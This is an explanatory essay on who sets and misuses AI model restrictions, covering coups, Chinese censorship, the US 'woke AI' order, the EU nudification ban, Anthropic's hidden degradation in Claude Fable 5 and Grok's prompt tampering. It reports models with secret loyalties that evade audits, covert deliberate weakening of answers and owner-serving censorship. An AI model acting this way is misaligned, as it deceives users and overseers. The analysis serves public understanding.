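Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe a danger that could come from the controllers themselves. Anyone who has tried to seize a country illegally has needed many people's help, including that of soldiers and officials, and some of them could refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a would-be dictator needs far fewer willing people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes one way this might begin, in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted, unsupervised access to its next model and gradually use it to gain power for themselves.

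Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve everyone normally but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small test models with such a loyalty and found that tests of the models' behavior mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could find it.

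Restrictions can also protect people against this danger. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, including a head of state or the developer's own chief executive. A model that reliably refused would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers used to provide, and removing every restriction in the name of freedom would give up that protection.

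Alignment alone doesn't protect against misuse by a model's developers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls a model "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. A model aligned in this sense would help its developers carry out a coup if they intended one.

A rule that binds the controller is harder to enforce than one that binds users, because the controller can retrain the model to remove it. Developers also have uses for versions that were never trained to refuse, such as the one used to write examples for Sharma and colleagues' classifiers. Outsiders can't learn anything about a copy that an executive runs inside the company by testing the public chatbot. A rule against helping with a coup therefore has to cover internal copies too, and no one person should be able to switch it off.

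## What happens when governments decide what a model may say?

China has gone furthest in using the law to control what models produce, and researchers have studied its models for signs of political censorship more closely than any other country's.

The heads of seven Chinese agencies signed the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, enforces them. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the Measures forbid content that incites separatism or undermines "national unity and social stability". Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes practically every public chatbot, must also pass a security assessment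 and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

### The test before release

To get a model approved in China, a developer had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the model's answers were safe, according to people familiar with the process. *The Wall Street Journal* reported this in July 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024). The same report said the developer also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Officials also sent batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, many of them about President Xi Jinping and other sensitive subjects, according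 to the *Financial Times*, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

Those figures came from anonymous sources, but China has since published a national standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft the standard. It requires fewer questions than the newspapers reported, though its numbers are minimums. A developer needs at least 2,000 questions to test its model's answers, at least 500 that the model must refuse, and at least 500 that it must not refuse. An assessor then draws at least 300 questions from each of the last two sets. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones.

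The permitted questions have to cover subjects including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The developer has to teach the model to answer such questions without "harming the national image". An easy way to do that is soft censorship, which means omitting or slanting information without telling the user.

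The standard requires restrictions at nearly every point where they can be applied. Developers must filter all their training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They must also train the model further for safety, check users' questions for forbidden content using tools such as a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and suspend users who keep entering such content. The forbidden content includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, sex discrimination and invasions of privacy, as well as calls to overthrow the socialist system, so a developer can't adopt the protective rules and leave out the political ones. CSET adds that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely its companies compete and how quickly they release models.

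The regulator also runs enforcement campaigns. According to its own report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that another campaign had removed over 5.61 million items, and that the makers of the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and answers. That campaign's announced targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors. A European regulator might choose the same targets, but in China the authorities that decide what is false also protect the party's account of events.

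China has extended its rules to chatbots that act like human companions. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that five agencies issued the new rules in April 2026 and that they took effect in July. The draft required providers to step in when a user threatened suicide. It also called for training data that conforms to state-mandated core values and traditional Chinese culture, according to Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm. Ball and Hackemann mention that the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has developed such data, a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

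### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 the same 145 questions about Chinese politics, on subjects such as protests, dissidents and Taiwan. They asked each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

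When Chinese models did answer, their answers were also shorter and sometimes false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Pan and Xu count inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, but they are weaker evidence than refusals because models also make up facts about people who aren't politically sensitive.

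In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) looked for both open refusals (hard censorship) and soft censorship. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about people born in China. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about people born in Russia, and their refusal rates were especially high in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its ordinary safety filters on, refused more than any other Western model, mostly about people from the United States and other developed countries. A model can therefore refuse most often about political figures from its home country without an authoritarian government behind it.

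Noels and colleagues looked for soft censorship by identifying facts about a person that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes, and checking which models left them out. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such facts. This finding rests on very few people, however, because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Most of the 14 models were also Western, so a Chinese model could count as censored just for differing from a Western consensus.

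DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so researchers can study it more directly by running it without DeepSeek's own filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 censored even without those filters and that three American models did not classify as harmful. They included only questions that R1 censored, so the total doesn't measure how often it censors ordinary questions.

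In 97.3% of these cases, R1 gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position instead of refusing. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it skipped the reasoning.

Naseh and colleagues then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, this time without first checking whether R1 would censor them. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. When they translated the original 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek may have put less effort into censoring answers in languages that matter less to the Chinese government.

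Training a model to censor a subject can take very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. But it also began to censor other topics related to China and to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions, so a developer may find it hard to censor one subject without affecting others.

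More recent models still give stock answers. When asked whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties, DeepSeek-V3.2 called the policy "scientifically based and timely", according to *DeepSeek for healthcare*. People outside China can get such answers too. In a test described in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots all followed the official line when questioned in simplified Chinese from accounts set to New York.

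### When a refusal has an innocent cause

A model may refuse to describe someone because its training data contains too little about them. Noels and colleagues found that some of the replies they had counted as refusals just stated that the model had no information about the person. In one case, the question had misspelled the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress. In another, Gemini's reply was only that there were two famous men called Michael Collins. Scarce training data makes such replies more likely, and they are better than invented biographies. But data about a Chinese dissident may be scarce because censors deleted it, so a reply that accurately reports a lack of information can still be a result of censorship.

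A lack of knowledge doesn't explain R1's censorship well. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, in R1's training, and V3 censored only 13% of the questions that R1 censored. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of those questions. DeepSeek therefore probably added much of the censorship when it trained R1, though these results can't show who at the company decided on it or why.

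Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than the government's rules. If the Chinese models refused because Chinese text contained too little about these subjects, asking in English should have greatly reduced refusals, but it reduced them only a little. If the models were just weaker or more cautious, they should also have refused questions on less sensitive subjects, but on 30 such questions the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was also the only one tested in a version from before the Measures took effect. Its university origins might also explain why it refused less, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

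Some questions about China are also dangerous in themselves. When Naseh and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on an existing public collection of sensitive prompts about China, it refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful. Counting all such refusals as political censorship would greatly exaggerate how much censorship there is.

A model may also be cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often 19 models agree to work with ordinary political claims and with 50 true claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The difference was under ten percentage points for ten of the models. Claude Opus 5 accepted 83% of the claims critical of China but 70% of the ordinary ones, so its refusals reflected general caution about politics. Models from two Chinese companies accepted a smaller share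 of the claims about China than of the ordinary ones, which general caution can't explain.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared matched requests about China and other countries, and found that Chinese-developed models refused most readily when a request could help people act together. They refused requests to mobilise people more often even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A filter for harm or criticism would have let many of these requests through. The refusals are consistent with the Measures, which single out services that can mobilise people.

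### How censored text reaches foreign models

A government can also influence models it has no power to regulate, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. Chinese censors delete criticism, and state media publish a great deal that anyone can copy for free, so a developer that collects Chinese text gets a selection the state has shaped. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) gave an early example, in which language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia, judged some headlines differently from tools trained on the Chinese Wikipedia.

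In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in modern models. They searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages that matched news articles the government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the collection, roughly 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, nearly a quarter of the documents that mentioned them matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer can't remove the material by blocking a few sites.

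Companies don't publish what they train their commercial models on, so Waight and colleagues gave several models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases word for word, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

They also tested how such text affects a model by training Meta's Llama 2, whose training data had included little Chinese, on articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, and a version trained on 64,000 of the articles answered that it isn't. Other state-controlled news on the same events had a weaker effect, so the cause wasn't just that Chinese writers tend to view China favourably.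 The experiment is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, but commercial developers mix in far more text from other sources, which may weaken the effect.

Commercial models' answers fit this explanation. People compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about Chinese politics asked in different languages, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if its media were less free, though this is only a correlation.

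OpenAI's staff didn't need to set any restriction for this to happen. Waight and colleagues think that states have so far influenced foreign models mostly by accident, but their finding gives governments a reason to do it deliberately.

### The American order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't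 correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that relies largely on disclosure. Companies must give agencies their acceptable use rules, a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for further details, such as how a company changed the model after its main training run. Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance does not list questions that a model must refuse.

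The administration says the order defends neutrality against developers who had already slanted their models. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The complaint has some basis, since Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. The administration also argues that the government, like any customer, may choose what it buys. The order leaves companies free to sell a different model to everyone else. It also doesn't decide which models they may release, which became a separate dispute in 2026.

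Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reply that the order isn't neutral because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. It objects to concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", though scholars study both. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model avoid such subjects before anyone complains, and ordinary users may then get the same version. Ball and Hackemann cite the removal of instructions about diversity as an example of the administration pressing companies to follow its agenda.

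Both sides are partly right. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) found that even American models differ significantly from one another on progressive values when they describe political figures. So developers do give their models different leanings, as the administration says. But the differences also show how hard it is to find a neutral position to measure a model against, and an official who decides whether a model is neutral has a lot of discretion. The disclosure rules carry less risk because they can reveal a slant without requiring an official to choose the correct one.

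### Europe's ban on nudification apps

The European Union has restricted one kind of content through open legislation. Since December 2, 2026, its AI Act has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nudification apps, which use AI to make fake nude or sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, about seven months after Grok began undressing strangers in photos on X. Both the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the amendment.

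The ban easily passes the two tests of misuse, because it protects people from a serious violation of their privacy and does not serve a small group at the users' expense. A regulator can also usually apply it without judging anyone's political opinions. Some cases may be awkward. A satirist's fake nude of a minister would presumably break the rule too, but that is a form of insult, and people would still be free to criticise the minister in other ways.

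| | China's content rules | US order on "woke AI" | EU nudification ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | Seven agencies, led by the internet regulator | The president, with guidance from the budget office | The European Parliament and member governments |
| What the public can read | The Measures and the standard, but not the test questions or keyword lists | The order and the guidance, but not necessarily what companies disclose to agencies | The full law |
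| What it covers | Political content, as well as crime, pornography, discrimination and privacy, in services for the public | Accuracy and ideological slant in language models that federal agencies buy | Fake sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material |
| What a court can review | Individual penalties, but not the validity of the Measures | The order and individual contract decisions | Penalties and the law itself |

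Court review matters most when a rule is vague. A Chinese developer can in principle sue over a fine, but Chinese courts have no power to strike down the Measures, however broadly the regulator reads "harming the nation's image". An American developer could argue that the order violates its freedom of speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. A developer would have a strong case if an agency refused to buy from it because of what its public chatbot says, and a weaker one if the agency objected only to the model it was buying.

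But a company that hopes for more federal contracts may quietly change its model rather than sue. Its users would have trouble suing in its place, because the order imposes no duties on them and they would probably never learn why the model's answers had changed.

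## Have companies used restrictions for their own ends?

A company can use restrictions to hold back its competitors or to promote its owner's politics. Proving that a company has done so requires evidence that somebody set the restriction deliberately and that it served the company or its owner at the users' expense. A slant in a model's answers doesn't prove misuse on its own, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. Some restrictions plausibly serve both the public and the company, so the motive is mixed.

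### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it published a 319-page system card, a report on the model's safety and abilities. In one paragraph, Anthropic said it would secretly weaken Fable's answers to people who wanted help building frontier models, for instance with the main training run, spreading training across many computers or designing AI chips. Deliberately weakening answers in secret is called hidden degradation.

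Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted it. Anthropic named three ways it could weaken an answer: altering the model's prompt, retraining only a small number of the model's parameters, or using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes.

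According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early prototypes of the safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. Users would have had trouble noticing the finished version, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic's original text stated that when someone used Fable to build their own AI, Fable would not hand the request to another model. Some news reports got this wrong. For example, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would default to a less capable model. The difference matters because anyone can test an older model that is a known product, but outsiders couldn't measure how weak the altered Fable was, since they didn't know when Anthropic was altering it.

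### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic gave safety as its main reason. In a February 2026 risk report, it had written that its work might help other developers build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. Anthropic was unsure whether speeding up AI development increases the overall danger. Faster progress leaves less time to study and regulate AI systems, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments.

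Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But a developer that is careless about safety may also ignore the terms, so Anthropic wanted a technical safeguard to enforce the rule.

Anthropic hid the safeguard so that it could block fewer requests. If users can see when a safeguard acts, they can reword a request until the warning disappears. To catch the rewordings, the developer then has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Without a warning, users can't tell which wording worked. Anthropic estimated that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

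After the criticism began, the company added a national security reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and reduce the American lead in computing.

### The objections and the reversal

Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to openly restrict what its model says about hacking and biology, even if the filters were frustrating. He objected to Anthropic misleading users, and asked why it hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research as well. He suspected "market entrenchment" because Anthropic had chosen a different method only for the subject in which it competes with its users. He also wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field.

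Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was worried about the reputation of safety work. Goldman reports his view that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the limit would hinder people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would widen its lead. He proposed instead that the leading developer should agree not to use its top model for such research, while others remain free to. This would slow the leader but help everyone behind it, including the less careful developers that Anthropic was worried about.

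The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the restriction but not the secrecy. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from building competing models with its product, even if some were commercial. But he argued that hiding the limit could make people suspicious of answers that Anthropic had not weakened. If users worried about 3% of requests, they would doubt a hundred answers for every one that Anthropic had weakened. A visible limit that stopped ten times as many requests would do less harm, he argued, because users would know when it applied and would still get a good answer from the older model.

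Mowshowitz also noticed a tension between the hidden safeguard and another part of the system card, where Anthropic assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. The safeguard deliberately made Claude worse at some of that research.

On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. By June 11 it had revised the system card. Flagged requests now go visibly to an older Opus model, as flagged hacking and biology requests do. Anthropic warned that the visible version would stop more harmless requests until it improved the classifier. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

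To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the measure in one paragraph of a 319-page report. Outsiders would otherwise have had great difficulty discovering a limit that affected three requests in 10,000. But few customers read a report that long, and those who did still couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened a particular answer, so they couldn't challenge it.

### One restriction, two motives

The restriction would have made sense for either safety or profit. A less careful developer might use Fable to build a dangerous model, and any developer might use it to build a product that takes Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also had investors to think about, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release.

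Anthropic's view of how it does good makes the two motives even harder to separate. In its risk report, the company argues that it can reduce the dangers of AI partly because it is a leading developer. It can test safety practices on some of the strongest models, make those practices cheaper, and show competitors and lawmakers that they are practical. This belief may be sincere, but it can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead, because protecting the company's lead would then seem to protect the public too.

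Outsiders can judge a developer's motive for a restriction partly by how much business the developer loses because of it. Anthropic's biology classifiers passed a broad range of questions to a weaker model, which probably made Fable less attractive to biologists who might have paid for it. This is fairly good evidence that the company was concerned about biological weapons, though it also had its reputation to protect. The limit on AI development affected very few customers, some of them potential competitors, so Anthropic's willingness to impose it is little help in judging its motive.

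The system card described kinds of work, such as designing chips, and made no exception for careful developers. If Anthropic was worried only about careless developers, it might have exempted careful ones, though it would have had trouble telling who was careful, since a careless developer can lie. National security is a good reason to stop a foreign chip maker, but a poor reason to stop an American academic.

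The system card's wording is also ambiguous. Anthropic mostly refers to safeguards for "frontier LLM development", but one heading calls them "competitive use safeguards". That could reveal a commercial purpose or just refer to the ban in Anthropic's terms on competing models. A commenter on the forum version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* guessed that Anthropic might also have trained Fable on internal documents and wanted to stop it from revealing trade secrets, but gave no evidence.

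The hidden degradation is certain, because Anthropic admitted it, but the motive was mixed. Nothing public shows that the safety reason was a pretext.

### Grok's instructions about Musk and South Africa

In February 2025, users of Grok found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk, who owns xAI, was then working for Trump's administration. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and changed the prompt without asking anyone.

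Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved, that the company's code reviewers had missed the change, and that xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. The accusations that Grok was told to ignore had some basis. eWeek mentions a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that counted at least 87 posts by Musk promoting election claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading.

This is a proven misuse of a restriction, because the instruction hid criticism of the company's owner from people who asked about it. It isn't proven that xAI's managers wanted the instruction. Users caught it because xAI let them read the prompt.

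In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Musk grew up in South Africa and had accused its leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", according to SpaceDaily. Musk's company, xAI, announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

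xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, as IT-Online reports, and to add checks on employees and round-the-clock monitoring. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the subject. That is weak evidence about who gave the order, because chatbots often make up explanations for their own behavior.

xAI itself says that somebody deliberately misused control of the prompt, so the misuse is proven here too, though it isn't proven who did it or why. If xAI's explanations of the two incidents are true, each time a single employee acting without permission changed what Grok told the public, and the company's checks failed.

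### How prompt changes moved Grok's politics

xAI made its next changes as a company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that a new system prompt in July 2025 told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them.

*The New York Times* measured the effect of such changes by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and comparing the answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

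By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But about a third of its answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses didn't have these instructions, and its answers were more neutral, much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the shift, though they clearly didn't give xAI precise control.

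Some individual answers changed completely:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the American left or right been more violent since 2016? | Grok couldn't say "without neutral statistics" (May 16) | The left has been associated with more violent incidents (after the July 6 prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | Potentially infinitely many (July 8) | Two, scientifically (July 11) |
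| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |

Musk had complained publicly about two of these subjects. In June, after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Several studies support Grok's original answer. The later answer doesn't strictly contradict it, because one side can commit more acts of violence while the other kills more people, but it used the measure that suited Musk's complaint. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that he also disliked Grok's answer about Western civilization and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer matched his own concern about falling birth rates.

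Musk says that Grok is politically neutral and that he is correcting a "woke" bias. He is right that developers give their models political leanings. Anyone could read Grok's new prompts on GitHub, but a user who believed that Grok was neutral had no reason to check them.

xAI's deliberate political steering is therefore proven, while its motive is mixed if Musk sincerely believed that the earlier answers were biased. His promises and the changes that followed are strong evidence that his opinions influenced the product. They don't prove that he personally ordered any particular line in the prompt, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether he was driving the changes.

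The steering also went beyond what xAI wanted. After Grok praised Hitler in early July, the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

A company can also give political instructions to the people who help train its model. Business Insider obtained internal xAI documents with instructions for data labelers to mark training examples that expressed "woke ideology", according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. These instructions are better evidence of xAI's intentions than Grok's answers are, but they don't show how much the labels changed the model.

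### Slants that nobody is known to have ordered

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treated this as proof that Grok had become a tool for the owner's propaganda. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* explains that Willison thought the model had probably inferred that Musk's views were relevant because he owns xAI. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult him, so deliberate misuse is unproven, although users would get answers shaped by Musk's opinions either way.

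Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that many of Grok's answers about immigration and transgender people ran counter to the views of its owner, Elon Musk. This shows that xAI didn't fully control Grok's answers in 2025, but it doesn't rule out attempts to increase that control.

More recent studies have found further differences but have not established who caused them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July discussed abortion with simulated users. When the user was strongly liberal, the average score for the model's stance fell from 9.24 to 4.41. With moderately liberal users, it stayed at 5.05. Each average comes from only 22 to 44 answers. The two versions are also different models, so new training data could explain the change as easily as a political decision could.

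In November 2026, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. For example, both describe how the governor of Ohio signed a law against abortion, but Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text rated Wikipedia's sentence as almost certainly not supporting conservatives and Grokipedia's as almost certainly supporting them. Anyone can make this comparison because the articles are public, but it can't show whether anyone at xAI asked for the slant.

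### Banning customers from building competitors

Most leading developers forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Anthropic says its own ban is standard across the industry. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop models that compete with it. Meta used to forbid using the output of its Llama models to improve other language models, but relaxed the rule in 2024.

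Developers have a reasonable argument for such terms. They spend enormous sums on training, and a competitor can copy some of the result cheaply by distillation (training on their models' answers). But a broad ban can also cover work that involves no copying. For example, a programmer who uses Claude to speed up the software that trains a new model may break the rule without training that model on Claude's answers. As AI research comes to depend more on AI models, such terms give today's leading developers more power over who can compete with them.

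Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale. Lambert thinks the company has published too little for outsiders to judge the accusation. He suspects companies could stop such copying only by making their models less useful to paying customers, and argues that they would get more sympathy if they explained this.

In June 2025, after news reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan told *TechCrunch* that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Kaplan thus stated the commercial motive openly. The decision hurt Windsurf's customers, who had no part in the dispute. But Anthropic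 did not present it as a safety measure, and the customers could see what had happened and switch to another product.

That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had also cut off OpenAI, days before the release of GPT-5. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff broke its terms by using Claude's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry and helps improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for comparisons and safety tests.

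Anthropic's motive was mixed. Anthropic was enforcing a rule that OpenAI had agreed to, and OpenAI has a similar rule. But Anthropic also wrote the rule, judged whether OpenAI had broken it and benefited from the penalty. The two companies' statements don't show how much of OpenAI's use was testing and how much was product development.

Competitors don't always lose access. In October 2026 Musk announced that his company's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5 along with other companies' models, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). If the arrangement works as he described it, a competitor can put Claude inside its own product. It still isn't allowed to use Claude to train a rival model, and Anthropic decides when a customer has broken that rule.

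## Who may use a powerful model, and what do open weights change?

Anthropic could cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude in under a week because Windsurf used the model over the internet and never had a copy of it. If Windsurf had built its product on a downloaded open-weight model, that model's developer could not have switched it off. A developer's power over its model's users therefore depends partly on how it gives them access.

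| Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | All use, if it chooses to look | Everything | All access |
| Vetted partners | Requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them, and who is asking | The model, and the safeguards for each partner | Any partner's access |
| The public, through a service | Requests and answers, often without knowing who is asking | The model, and the safeguards for everyone or for some accounts | Any account, or the whole model |
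| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing that happens on other people's computers | Only later versions | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Developers began to use the middle of this range after an early experiment with delayed release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and then the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University had already published their own copy of about the same size, so OpenAI had controlled access to the full model's abilities for only about six months.

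A delayed release still ends with everyone having the model. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Each step towards openness lets more outsiders study a model and leaves the developer less able to limit misuse.

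### Trusted access in 2026

Some developers offer trusted access because a classifier can't identify who is typing. They vet people first, then give those who pass a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets. Developers have used trusted access mostly for cybersecurity, where the people who repair software need the same skills as those who attack it.

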